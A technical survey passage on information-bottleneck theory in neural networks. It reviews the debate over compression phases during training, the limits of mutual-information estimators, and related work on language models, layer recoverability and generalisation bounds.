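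The comparison does not support this conclusion. The objective has no target Y. It adds the rate to the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its cluster, which makes this an ordinary rate-distortion problem with a chosen distortion. The distances are measured in a model's embedding space because human categories have no embeddings of their own. The clustering algorithm, k-means, searches for clusters that make these distances small. Human categories did not arise that way, so they would score worse even if people were perfectly efficient by some other measure. The weight β is also fixed at 1, so the objective adds bits to squared distances whose scale varies from model to model.

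Shani and colleagues found no correlation between a language model's score on the objective and its performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Testing human efficiency in the bottleneck's sense would require a target outside the language models, such as the properties people have to predict about an item. Colour research uses a model of perception as its target.

### Combining the two

One could use the curve to find which tolerances are attainable, then apply the threshold theorems to derive what follows from them. The deterministic bottleneck is the right version for this because the translation theorem requires latents that are functions of the observables.

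Take the earlier coin, which lands heads either 30 or 70 per cent of the time depending on its type, and let X and Y be two batches of 21 flips. The batches share 0.805 bits. Let T record which side was more common in X. Once β exceeds 1.34, T scores better on the deterministic objective than an empty summary. The mediation error of T is 0.058 bits, X determines T, and Y leaves 0.254 bits of uncertainty about T. T is therefore a natural latent at a threshold of ε = 0.26 bits but not at 0.2, and we did not need to guess ε in advance.

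Suppose Bob has any other latent with a mediation error of at most 0.058 bits. By the theorem, his uncertainty about T is at most 0.058 + 0.254 = 0.312 bits, so his best guess is wrong at most 16 per cent of the time. If Bob's latent is the more common side in Y, his actual uncertainty is 0.292 bits, which is close to the bound, and the two latents differ 5 per cent of the time.

This procedure suggests setting β = 2. For two agents whose summaries have the same errors, the theorem's bound is ε_med + H(T|Y), which equals H(T) − 2I(T;Y) plus a constant. Minimising the deterministic objective at β = 2 therefore minimises the bound. The bound is useful only if it is well below H(T), which is one bit here.

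If a scan finds a good T, then T's tolerance is attainable, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists, because the algorithms can stop at a local optimum. The scan also covers only summaries of X, so it misses the type of the coin in the example. The type explains all the dependence, and its redundancy errors in the stochastic version are only 0.091 bits each, but nobody can compute it exactly from one batch. The theorem that turns such latents into deterministic ones has too large a constant to help here.

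The method works best when a few well-separated values account for most of the dependence, as the two types of coin do. With 100 flips per batch instead of 21, the errors become tiny and the theorem gives almost perfect translation. For colours, or a coin whose bias can take any value, the scan would find only large tolerances. The theorems then guarantee very little, which leaves the curve to describe the possible summaries.

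## Do neural networks go through a compression phase during training?

Some small networks go through a compression phase, but it is not a general property of training. Whether one appears depends on the activation function, the starting weights, the task and how researchers measure information. The question matters because the claim that networks compress came with a larger one, that training moves a network's layers towards the information curve. If that were true, the curve would describe the summaries that networks learn, not just the possible ones.

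### Layers as points in a plane

A deep neural network computes its output through a series of layers, each a list of numbers called the activations of its units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function. Training adjusts the weights to make the outputs match the labels of a set of examples.

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, treated each layer of a network as a representation T of the input X, with the label as the target Y. Each layer depends only on the one before it, so the layers form a Markov chain, and by the data-processing inequality neither rate nor relevance can rise from one layer to the next. On the information plane, which plots relevance against rate, each layer is a point, and the network is a path that starts at the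 upper right and moves left and down. No layer can lie above the information curve.

A good layer should discard much of what the previous layer contains and lose little relevance in doing so. For layer i, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed the score

I(Tᵢ₋₁;Tᵢ) + βI(Y;Tᵢ₋₁|Tᵢ),

where the second term is the relevance lost at that step and a lower score is better. Moving to a deeper layer then corresponds to lowering β. They also linked the number of layers to the phase transitions along the curve. A single unit can only separate its inputs with a flat boundary, which works best when the inputs are independent given the label. Where they are not, the network needs another layer to transform them first, and Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested that these places coincide with transitions.

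In 2015 this was a conjecture, and the path of the layers in Tishby and Zaslavsky's diagram was hypothetical. They saw no reason to believe that existing training methods would reach the optimum, though they expected trained layers to move toward it. All layers can lie exactly on the information bottleneck curve only if successive refinement holds, and it often fails. The losses that Charvin and colleagues measured were small, so the layers could still lie close to the curve.

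### The experiment of 2017

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tested the idea in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, on a problem small enough to tabulate completely. The input is 12 bits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, so there are 4,096 equally likely patterns. Patterns that are rotations of each other have the same label probabilities. This sorts the patterns into 64 classes, which are the minimal sufficient statistic for rules of this kind. This statistic has a rate of at most 6 bits, compared with 12 bits for the input. The two labels are about equally common, and the input has about 0.99 bits of information about the label.

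The network had fully connected layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. The activation function was tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, except in the final layer, which used a similar curve between 0 and 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the network by stochastic gradient descent, which at each step uses a random batch of examples to estimate how the error changes with each weight (the gradient) and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. They added no penalty for complexity.

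To get finite values for the information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced each activation by its bin. A layer's value was the list of its units' bins. They computed rate and relevance over all 4,096 patterns, including those the network had not seen in training, and repeated the procedure with 50 random sets of starting weights and training examples.

The 50 networks followed similar paths through the plane. The relevance of the layers rose for the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training examples), which Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the fitting phase. The rate then fell for the rest of the 10,000 epochs, which they called the compression phase. Compression took up most of the training time, although the training objective had no term that rewarded it.

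Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to noise in stochastic gradient descent. Until about epoch 350, the average gradient in each layer was much larger than its variation between batches, so the weights drifted steadily towards lower error. After that, the variation was much larger than the average, and the weights moved almost at random among settings with low error. They argued that this diffusion maximises the entropy of the weights, subject to the low error, and concluded that it also maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input given a layer, and so lowers the rate.

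They used the same argument to explain why many layers help. In simple diffusion, entropy grows with the logarithm of time, so compressing by an amount c takes time proportional to e^c. If a network needs c = 6, one layer takes e⁶ ≈ 403 units of time, while six layers that each compress by 1 take 6e ≈ 16 in total. In their experiments, a network with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) still had low relevance after 10,000 epochs, while one with six hidden layers reached full relevance within 400.

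Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also compared the trained layers with the information curve. For each layer, they searched for the β at which the encoder equation best reproduced the layer's encoder. The layers were very close to the curve, and deeper layers had a lower β. This closeness is weak evidence of compression in this task, because the curve is nearly flat beyond a rate of 1 bit. A one-bit summary that records only the more likely label already has a relevance of at least 0.95 bits, and no summary has more than 0.99. A layer that keeps all the information about the label is therefore close to the curve whether it holds 2 bits about the input or all 12. Matching the encoder equation is a more demanding test, because the equation treats patterns with the same predictions alike, which excludes a layer that keeps all 4,096 patterns apart.

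According to the abstract of *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, the tradeoff between layers also disappears when the input fully determines the label. If the classifier makes no errors, its output has a relevance of H(Y), the highest possible. No earlier layer can have less, so all layers have the same relevance and differ only in rate. The 2017 task comes close to this case.

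Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby found the same two phases when the labels came from a second rule, a "committee machine", in which several simple units vote. On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, they checked only the gradients, which also changed from drift to diffusion. They suspected that the two phases were a general property of stochastic gradient descent but said this should be verified on larger problems.

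### Changing the activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, used the original code to reproduce the two phases with tanh. They then replaced tanh with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. Most practical networks at the time used ReLU or something similar. Because a ReLU's output has no upper limit, they sorted its activations into 100 equal bins between the lowest and highest values reached during training. The rate of every ReLU layer rose throughout training, and no compression phase appeared. Both networks classified new examples well.

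They traced the difference to the way a tanh unit saturates. Consider a single unit with activation tanh(wX), where X is a standard normal input and w is the weight. After binning, the unit's rate is the entropy of the bin. With the 30 bins of the 2017 experiment, it comes to:

| Weight w | Share of inputs in the two end bins | Rate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.64 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.88 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.04 |
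| 100 | 99% | 1.15 |

With a small weight, all activations lie near zero and occupy only a few bins. At w = 1 they spread almost evenly over the 30 bins, for which the maximum rate is 4.91 bits. With a large weight, nearly every activation is close to −1 or 1, so little more than the sign of the input can be inferred from the bin. The weights of a tanh network usually start small and have to grow, because with small weights the network can compute only nearly linear functions. The measured rate therefore first rises and then falls. The size of the weights in the 2017 networks also increased significantly during training.

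With bins of a fixed width, half of a ReLU's inputs give zero and share a bin. The other half spread over more bins as the weight grows, so the rate can only go up. Each doubling of the weight adds about half a bit to it.

A layer of many units could also compress in other ways, for example by ignoring some directions of the input. To look for this, Saxe and colleagues used linear networks, which have no activation function. If X is Gaussian with covariance Σ, a layer computes WX, and the calculation adds noise of variance 1 to each unit, then the rate is exactly

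I(X;T) = ½ log₂ det(WΣWᵀ + 1),

where 1 stands for the identity matrix. No binning or estimation is necessary. They trained a network with 100 inputs and a hidden layer of 100 units on 100 examples from a random linear rule with noise. Its rate rose throughout training.

Saxe and colleagues acknowledged that this task gave the network little to discard, since all inputs varied equally and all affected the label. They therefore built a second task in which 30 inputs affected the label and 70 were noise. The network's information about the 70 noise inputs grew at first and then fell, so it did compress the irrelevant inputs. But the total rate still rose, and this compression happened while the network was learning the relevant inputs, not in a separate phase afterwards.

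### Testing the role of noise

If random gradients cause compression, removing the randomness should prevent it. Saxe and colleagues trained the same networks by full-batch gradient descent, which has no randomness because it computes each gradient from all the training examples. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before, and the ReLU networks did not compress with either method. The gradients also changed from drift to diffusion in every network they examined, including linear and ReLU networks that never compressed.

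They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. The entropy of the weights describes how much the weights would vary across many training runs, while H(X|T) describes the uncertainty about the input in a single trained network, whose weights are fixed. The entropy of the weights can be high even when H(X|T) is low. For example, if a linear layer has as many units as inputs and you draw its weights at random, you can almost always recover the input exactly from the activations, however widely the weights vary between draws.

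This is the strongest part of the critique because it does not depend on which estimate of information is correct. Even with the 2017 estimator, some networks compressed without gradient noise, while others had noisy gradients but did not compress. Gradient noise may still contribute to compression in other settings, but it cannot explain the compression in the original experiment.

### The reply and the argument over estimators

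Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the public website OpenReview while the critique by Saxe and colleagues was under review for the ICLR conference. In a reply titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", they wrote, "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and gave an example of a ReLU network that showed both phases. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) recount the exchange in *Information Bottleneck*.

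Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators. One treats each activation as if it had a little Gaussian noise, and the other uses the distance from each activation pattern to its nearest neighbours. With both estimators, several tanh layers compressed but ReLU layers did not.

The 2019 journal version of *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues) emphasizes the measurement of information more than the 2018 version does. The exact information between the input and a layer of a deterministic network is generally infinite, so any finite value depends on an assumption about bins or noise that is not part of the network. The conclusion about one-sided activation functions such as ReLU also became more cautious, changing from "not compress in general" to "not always compress".

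The choice of bins matters even for tanh. In another test, Saxe and colleagues divided the weighted sum that enters the tanh function, rather than the activations, into equal intervals. This makes the activation bins much narrower near −1 and 1, where saturated units lie. With these bins, most layers of the same tanh network no longer showed compression. The objection that the result depends on the estimator therefore applies to the original finding as well as to the critique.

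The amount of compression varies with the shape of the activation function. With the Gaussian-noise estimator, networks using softsign, which levels off on both sides more slowly than tanh, compressed modestly. Networks using softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, did not compress.

### Replications with other estimators and tasks

Morteza Noshad, Yu Zeng and Alfred Hero applied EDGE, their estimator based on dependence graphs, to the ReLU example from the critique. Lorenzen and colleagues report that Noshad and coauthors observed both phases. The main difference from the critique was thus the estimator.

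In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell explained how the choice of bins could hide compression. The largest activations in a ReLU network differ by up to two orders of magnitude between layers and epochs. If one set of bins covers the whole range, some layers have nearly all their activations in the lowest bin for part of training. Chelombiev and colleagues instead chose new bins for each layer at each epoch, so that every bin contained the same number of distinct activation values. Their second estimator scaled the added noise to the largest activation in the layer.

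They used the 2017 task and a similar network, with hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units, and trained 50 copies for each activation function. Individual ReLU networks behaved differently depending only on their random starting weights. Some compressed first and fitted afterwards, some only fitted, and in others the rate of the hidden layers hardly changed. These differences mostly cancelled in the average, so the average rate stayed roughly constant. Tanh networks compressed most strongly, but networks using ELU, Swish or centred softplus, which do not level off on both sides, also compressed on average. Saturation is therefore not necessary for compression, at least as these estimators measure it.

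Fixed and adaptive bins give different results for ReLU partly because they treat the scale of the activations differently. If all of a layer's activations double, the information estimate rises with fixed bins but stays the same with bins that adapt to the layer. There is a good argument for ignoring scale with ReLU, because doubling a layer's incoming weights and biases and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Some of the rise in rate that Saxe and colleagues measured in ReLU networks may therefore reflect only the growth of the weights.

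Chelombiev and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the weights. Averaged over the random starts, these networks compressed clearly late in training, and a stronger penalty drew the layers closer together in the information plane. The penalty in the training objective causes this compression, whereas the 2017 claim was about spontaneous compression.

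Marylou Gabrié and colleagues changed the task and found that even ReLU networks can compress during learning if the input contains both relevant and irrelevant information, according to *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026). This fits the test with 70 irrelevant inputs, although the linear network's total rate still rose in that test. Irrelevant information in the input makes compression more likely, but the total rate falls only if the network discards more irrelevant information than it gains relevant information.

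Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the estimation problem by rounding every activation to one of 256 values during training. The network itself computed with the rounded values, so the information was finite and could be computed exactly. On the 2017 task, averaged over 50 runs, the output layer showed both phases with either tanh or ReLU. With tanh, the last hidden layer also compressed and the earlier ones hardly changed, but with ReLU no hidden layer compressed. This largely supports Saxe and colleagues on ReLU, but it also shows that compression in tanh networks is not merely a product of bins that researchers add afterwards.

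In a second experiment on handwritten digits, Lorenzen and colleagues used a ReLU network whose hidden layers narrowed from 16 units to 8, 4 and 2. The ReLU layers did show small compression phases, around epoch 1,500 of 3,000. The narrow layers limited accuracy to about 90 per cent. Wider networks exceeded 95 per cent, but they preserved almost all the information about the input, and only their last layer could be distinguished in the information plane. So the activation function alone does not determine whether a network compresses.

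### How later work describes the dispute

Lorenzen and colleagues drew on a review by Bernhard Geiger to sort 21 studies by whether they had observed a compression phase. Six had, six had not, and nine had mixed results. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, the first author of the 2017 paper that reported compression, worked with Alexander Alemi on infinite ensembles of infinitely wide networks, for which many information quantities can be calculated, and they found no compression phase. The studies used different networks, tasks and estimators, so their results are not directly comparable, but the counts are hard to reconcile with compression being a general law of training.

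Lorenzen and colleagues hoped to resolve the controversy but wrote that they could not, because their exact results depended on the architecture. They concluded that the 2017 observations were not artefacts of binning, and that the critics were also right that some networks do not compress.

Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), still presents the two phases as a result about stochastic gradient descent. It also maintains that a network's layers converge to the information curve, and attributes this convergence to the compression phase. Its abstract does not limit either claim to particular activation functions.

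Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei are more cautious and distinguish a compressed layer from a compression phase. A ReLU layer whose rate never falls during training can still hold much less information than the input, because its random starting weights had already discarded some. On their reading, the critique rules out a universal late phase but not compression itself. The distinction is useful for comparing networks with the curve, since that comparison depends only on a layer's final position in the plane, not on how it got there.

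By October 2026, Spiridonov and colleagues treated the dispute as background. They note that Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in ReLU networks, and they list Gabrié's positive result alongside this. They also cite Kristoffer Wickstrøm and colleagues, who found fitting and compression in VGG16, a 16-layer image network far larger than the 2017 network. Citing Geiger, they add that the choice of estimator profoundly affects the results. Their own study avoids estimating mutual information and measures how well a decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output.

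## What do information measurements in a neural network measure?

Information measurements in a neural network mostly measure how closely a layer clusters different inputs, at a scale the researcher sets by choosing a bin size or noise level. The mutual information between the input and a layer of an ordinary network is usually infinite or constant, so training can't lower it. A falling rate in the information plane can still reflect a real change in the geometry of the activations.

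### Infinite or constant information

An ordinary network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. If the input has a continuous distribution, a layer's information about it is typically infinite. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy restate a 2018 theorem by Rana Ali Amjad and Bernhard Geiger showing that this is true for every layer and almost all weights. The theorem applies to smooth, strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh, and to leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. It includes narrow layers because even a single real number has infinitely many digits.

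Researchers often treat the dataset as the whole distribution, which makes the information finite but constant. With n different, equally likely inputs, H(X) = log n. If a layer gives each input its own activation pattern, T determines X, so I(X;T) = log n and I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). For the 4,096 inputs of the 2017 experiment, I(X;T) is then 12 bits. Even one tanh unit can give every input a different activation. Its weighted sum is the same for two inputs only if the weights satisfy an exact equation, such as w₁ = w₂ + w₃, and random weights satisfy such an equation with probability zero. In exact arithmetic, every layer of the tanh network therefore stays at the same point in the information plane throughout training.

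ReLU is a partial exception. It sets all negative inputs to zero, so a ReLU layer can merge inputs and lose information.

These facts also make the bottleneck objective a poor training target for deterministic networks, as Amjad and Geiger argued. If the rate is infinite, or if both terms are constant, the objective cannot be used to compare different weights. With ReLU or a step function the objective can vary, but Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that it is then piecewise constant. On a finite dataset, the rate depends only on which inputs share an activation pattern, and a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change this grouping. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it to improve the weights. Possible remedies include adding noise to the activations or the weights and replacing mutual information with another measure. The variational bottleneck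 avoids the problem because its encoder is random.

### A falling measurement with no loss of information

Researchers add noise to get a finite value that varies, and Chelombiev and colleagues describe binning as one way to add it. The following example shows how binned information can fall even though the layer keeps every input distinct.

Let X take the eight values ±1, ±2, ±3 and ±4 with equal probability, let the label be the sign of X, and let a single unit compute tanh(wX). Divide the range from −1 to 1 into ten bins of width 0.2. As the weight w grows, the activations spread out and then saturate:

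| Weight w | Activations for X = 1, 2, 3, 4 | Binned rate (bits) | Actual rate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100, 0.197, 0.291, 0.380 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.291, 0.537, 0.716, 0.834 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.762, 0.964, 0.995, 0.999 | 1.81 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.964, 0.9993, 0.99999, 0.9999998 | 1 | 3 |

The binned rate rises and then falls, like the two phases of the 2017 experiment, while the binned relevance is 1 bit at every weight. At w = 2 the eight activations are all different, so one can still recover the exact input, even though the binned measurements make the unit look like the minimal sufficient statistic, which is the sign of X.

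The result depends on the bin width. At w = 2, bins of width 0.0001 give 2.5 bits instead of 1, and bins of width 0.00001 give the full 3 bits.

Binned estimates can also violate the data-processing inequality. If a second unit takes the output of the first at w = 0.1 and computes tanh of three times that value, its activations fall into eight bins. The binned rate then rises from 2 bits to 3 between the layers, which is impossible for real information. When Lorenzen and colleagues repeated the 2017 task with a ReLU network and 30 bins, the measured relevance also violated the inequality by rising from one layer to a later one. Geiger had noted the same violation in his review of information-plane studies.

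In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues varied the bin width on the original tanh network. With wide bins, the curves rose and fell during training, and their shape changed with the width. With bins of width 0.0001, the measured rate was about 12 bits in all five hidden layers at almost every epoch, as the theory predicts. However, the binned rate of the last hidden layer fell towards the end of training at every width they plotted, so the binned measurement does reflect a real change in the network.

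### Clustering

To find out what information measurements in a neural network measure, Goldfeld and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit, both in training and in use. The noise makes the layers lose information in the ordinary sense, so I(X;T) is finite and depends on the weights.

Small amounts of noise hardly change what such a network does. Without noise, an image network trained on handwritten digits made 50 errors on the validation images. It made 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 86 with 0.2, and about 2,200 with 0.5. With little noise, its activations also resembled those of the network without noise.

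Their simplest example has one tanh unit, four inputs, and noise with standard deviation 0.01. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 have one label, and 3 has the other. At first the weight is zero, so all four activations coincide and carry no information about the input. As the weight grows, the activations move apart, and the information approaches 2 bits once the noise no longer blurs them together. Then the activations for −3, −1 and 1 reach the flat end of tanh one after another and merge there. Each merger lowers the information, first to about 1.5 bits and then to 0.81 bits, which is the entropy of the label. The two drops come after roughly 1,000 and 10,000 epochs.

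With more noise, the first three activations are indistinguishable at every weight, so the information only rises as the two classes separate. The activations still move as before, which means that whether this unit "compresses" depends on the noise level.

Goldfeld and colleagues found the same link between clustering and information in a noisy version of the 2017 tanh network. The information in its fifth hidden layer rose until epoch 28 while the activation patterns moved apart. It began to drop around epoch 80, when patterns of the same class started to cluster. Later, saturated units pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube of possible activations, and the information fell further.

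They then tested the explanation by preventing the clusters from forming, using a penalty that keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal and so stops most units from saturating. The network formed no tight clusters, and the compression disappeared apart from small changes at the start. A linear version of the network, whose units cannot saturate, still formed clusters and compressed. A ReLU version hardly compressed, because the patterns that gathered at zero were offset by others that spread out along the positive axis. Clustering therefore predicts compression better than the choice of activation function does.

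For an ordinary network without noise, the binned rate equals the entropy of the bins. This entropy is high when the patterns spread over many bins and low when they fall into a few, so it measures clustering even though it does not estimate I(X;T). On this reading, the compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 was real clustering, which they wrongly described as a decrease in I(X;T).

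Both measurements break down in large layers. The number of samples needed to estimate the information in a noisy layer grows exponentially with the layer's width. Goldfeld and colleagues proved a guarantee that, for the small 2017 network, requires four billion samples to keep the error near 0.8 nats. They used four million, after checking that more samples did not change the estimate.

Binning fails for a related reason. In the digit network, even two bins per unit gave about 13.3 bits in every layer at every epoch, the maximum for 10,000 images. One of the layers has 128 units, so two bins per unit make 2¹²⁸ cells, and nearly every image gets its own cell. Yet the network clustered its inputs. When Goldfeld and colleagues binned the units of that layer one at a time, the entropy of most units declined over the 128 epochs, on average by at least 0.37 bits. After a single epoch, the distances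 between patterns also separated images of the same digit from images of different digits much better in the two fully connected layers than in the earlier layers.

### Exact information in networks with few digits

Computers store activations with finitely many digits, so a real network can map different inputs to the same activations. For example, in the common 32-bit format, tanh of any number above about 9 rounds to exactly 1. The 8-bit networks of Lorenzen and colleagues strengthen this effect by rounding every activation to one of 256 values.

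The network cannot use information that this rounding discards, so the data-processing inequality holds for the measured rate. By contrast, bins that a researcher adds afterwards discard information that the network still uses.

The rate still depends on the number format. In 32-bit versions of the networks, almost no information disappeared between layers. In 4-bit versions, the layers separated clearly in the information plane, but the networks also fitted the data worse. This suggests that coarse bins miss distinctions that a network needs.

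The width of a layer matters too. The output layer has two units whose values must add up to one, so at 8-bit precision it can hold at most 8 bits and has to merge some of the 4,096 patterns. The last hidden layer has three units and can hold 24 bits, so a merger there reflects what the network learned and not a lack of space. Most practical layers are so wide that even 8-bit rounding merges almost nothing. The same was true of a convolutional network, and Lorenzen and colleagues concluded that exact calculations are a limited tool for analysing deep learning.

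The 21 studies in Geiger's tally probably disagree partly because their measurements depend on scale. Different bins, noise levels and number formats test for clustering at different scales, so the same network can show clustering in one test but not in another.

### A bottleneck without a hidden layer

Some recent work changes the quantity instead of the estimator. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, replace the rate with a complexity term that does not refer to any hidden layer. For an input with N features it is

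(1/2N) Σᵢ [ I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q) ].

Here Xᵢ is one feature and X₋ᵢ is all the others. Q combines the network's output with the label and gives more weight to pairs that occur together more often than chance would predict. The term is low when the correct output depends on all features jointly and no part of the input reveals much by itself.

A network that receives two random bits and always computes the first one has a complexity of 0.5 bits. If it instead always computes whether the two bits differ, the complexity is zero, because neither bit alone gives any information about the output. The information between the input and the output is 1 bit in both cases. A fall in this complexity therefore means that the output has come to depend more on combinations of features, not necessarily that any layer has discarded information.

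The new term is finite for discrete features and outputs. For continuous ones it can be infinite, and Westphal and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is then sometimes infinity minus infinity. They interpret this case as a sign that part of the input is enough for the prediction. But it can also arise simply because a network has two or more real-valued outputs. Fixing all features but one then typically confines the outputs to a curve, which makes the information infinite.

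The experiments measured the complexity with bins and showed a compression phase for five activation functions, including ReLU. They also included residual networks, a type of image classifier with connections that skip layers, trained on CIFAR-10 at depths from 20 to 110 layers. Each image was reduced to 50 numbers, and the measurements used 30 bins and the first 5,000 training images. Complexity fell during training at every depth, while the ordinary information plane showed little or no compression.

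Two other estimators do not confirm the result for residual networks. Kernel density estimates, which replace the bins with a smooth bump around each data point, gave no interpretable pattern for either the new measure or the old one, and neither did estimates based on Gaussian copulas. Westphal and colleagues call the kernel results "strong validation" of their main findings. This is fair for the comparison of activation functions, where the kernel estimates also showed compression, but not for the residual networks.

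The binning may be the problem. Thirty bins for each of 49 features make about 10⁷² cells for 5,000 images. If the estimate bins all the features jointly, as the method of Saxe and colleagues does, nearly every image falls in its own cell. The estimate of I(X₋ᵢ;Q) then equals the entropy of Q, whatever the features contain, and at least half of the measured complexity depends only on how varied the outputs are.

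### Language models as lossy compression

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, extended the information plane to large language models. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through each published training checkpoint of OLMo2, a family of open models.

Ordinary bins would need far too much memory for such models, so they used softer ones. They chose 100 random directions in a layer's activation space and computed the cosine between each activation vector and each direction. They turned the cosines into 100 probabilities, so that an activation belongs mostly to the directions nearest to it. They averaged these probabilities over all the text and, separately, over all occurrences of each token (a word or part of a word). The model's rate is the entropy of the first average minus the entropy of the second, averaged over tokens and layers. They computed the relevance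 the same way, but grouped activations by the next token. Both are expressed as fractions of log 100, or 6.6 bits.

This quantity is well defined and equals the mutual information between the token and a direction drawn at random with those 100 probabilities. The model never draws such a direction, so the measurement describes a very coarse summary of the activations, which also ignores their length. Conklin and colleagues claim only to estimate a value that allows comparisons between models on the same text, not the true entropy.

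As the 7-billion-parameter model trained, rate and relevance first rose together. Then, as the model's prediction error levelled off, the rate began to fall while the relevance stayed high. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path, but the 1-billion-parameter model did not compress meaningfully after the first phase. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with 50 directions instead of 100 and with two other sets of text.

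Conklin and colleagues conclude that training brings models close to optimal compression. The evidence for this is weaker, because they did not compare the models with the information curve itself. The algorithm for computing the curve did not converge for vocabularies above 50,000 tokens, so they compared the models with the line on which relevance equals rate. The curve can lie well below this line. For the noisy bit, for example, the curve's initial slope is 0.64, while the line's slope is 1.

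The line may not be a valid limit for the token-level measurements. Relevance cannot exceed rate if the activations depend on the next token only through X, but X here is only the current token, and the activations also depend on earlier ones. An activation that held a prediction based on earlier tokens and nothing about the current token would have zero rate and positive relevance. When Conklin and colleagues used four tokens of context, some models appeared above the line, which they attribute to sparse data.

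Across 47 open models, the ratio of relevance to rate had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks, compared with −0.38 for the rate alone and 0.08 for the relevance alone. The study is good evidence that a model's activations come to depend less on the current token relative to the next one, but it does not show how much of its input a language model forgets.

### Recovering a layer's input

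Spiridonov and colleagues measure how well a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output, which requires neither bins nor noise. For each convolutional layer of nine image classifiers, they took small patches of the layer's input from 40,000 images and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct each patch from the layer's output. Recoverability is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder reproduces on 8,000 other images.

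In seven of the nine networks, among layers whose filters cover more than one position, the decoder recovered nearly all of the variance in the first but only 10 to 40 per cent in the last. Each value refers to the layer's own input, not the original image, so the decline isn't the accumulated loss of earlier layers. The best predictor of the share recovered was how many dimensions the patches effectively occupy relative to the number of outputs the layer has for them.

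The study compared each trained layer with the same layer with random weights to isolate the effect of training. Across 13 networks, including four trained on smaller images, the trained weights preserved less of the input on average in 10. The differences were small, ranging from −0.103 to +0.039 across networks. Because the study compares finished networks with random ones, it cannot show whether networks lose information about the input in a late phase of training.

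Recoverability is finite and varies with the weights, but it depends on the decoder. In layers that reduce the dimension of their input, larger decoders recovered more, so the values from linear decoders are lower bounds. The difference in recoverability between trained and random weights was more stable, and its sign stayed the same in 18 of 20 cases after a switch to a much larger decoder.

Spiridonov and colleagues also compared recoverability with exact mutual information in cases simple enough to calculate it. For black-and-white patches of nine pixels, observed through noise, the rank correlation was 0.85 with a linear decoder and 0.97 with the best possible decoder. For Gaussian models of the patches in four layers of one network, however, the two measures ranked trained and random filters in opposite orders in 6 of 16 comparisons. In one layer, at the lowest noise level, the trained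 filters kept 206 bits about the patch and the random filters kept 261. In two deeper layers, the trained filters also kept less information than the random ones, yet they allowed a better reconstruction at low noise. Mutual information counts every direction of the input that survives the noise, including those that hardly vary, while recoverability mostly reflects the directions with the largest variance.

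## Does compression explain why networks generalise?

Compression alone does not explain why networks generalise. The most modest claim, that compression accompanies good performance on new data, is true of some groups of networks and false of others. A stronger claim is that a low rate guarantees a small generalisation gap, the difference between a network's average loss on new data and on its training examples. This holds only if the guarantee also accounts for how much the encoder has learned from its training set. The claim that compression causes networks to generalise has the least support, because some networks generalise well without compressing and others compress but generalise poorly.

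### Estimates from a finite sample

In 2010, Shamir and colleagues asked how far rate and relevance, computed from sample frequencies, can lie from their true values. Suppose someone chooses the encoder for T before seeing a sample of m pairs (x, y). With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated relevance then differs from the true relevance by at most

√(log(4/δ) / (2m)) · (3|T| + 2) · log m

plus a term of order |T||Y|/m, which is small when m is large. Here |T| and |Y| are the numbers of values of T and Y. The error limit grows in proportion to |T| and does not depend on the number of values of X, so nobody has to estimate the full joint distribution. The limit is loose, however. If T and Y have two values each, a million pairs guarantee an error below 0.24 bits at 95 per cent confidence. Ten thousand pairs guarantee nothing, because the limit then exceeds one bit, the most that T could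 tell you about Y.

In practice, people choose T using the same sample, and a second theorem covers this case by holding for all encoders at once. Its bound depends on how much p(t|x) varies with x, and it falls to zero when T is independent of X. The rate does not appear in the bound, but both fall as T depends less on X. In the worst case, the bound grows roughly with √(|T||X|/m). The joint distribution has |X||Y| entries, so the theorem helps most when T has far fewer values than Y, for example when grouping documents into a few clusters based on a vocabulary of thousands of words.

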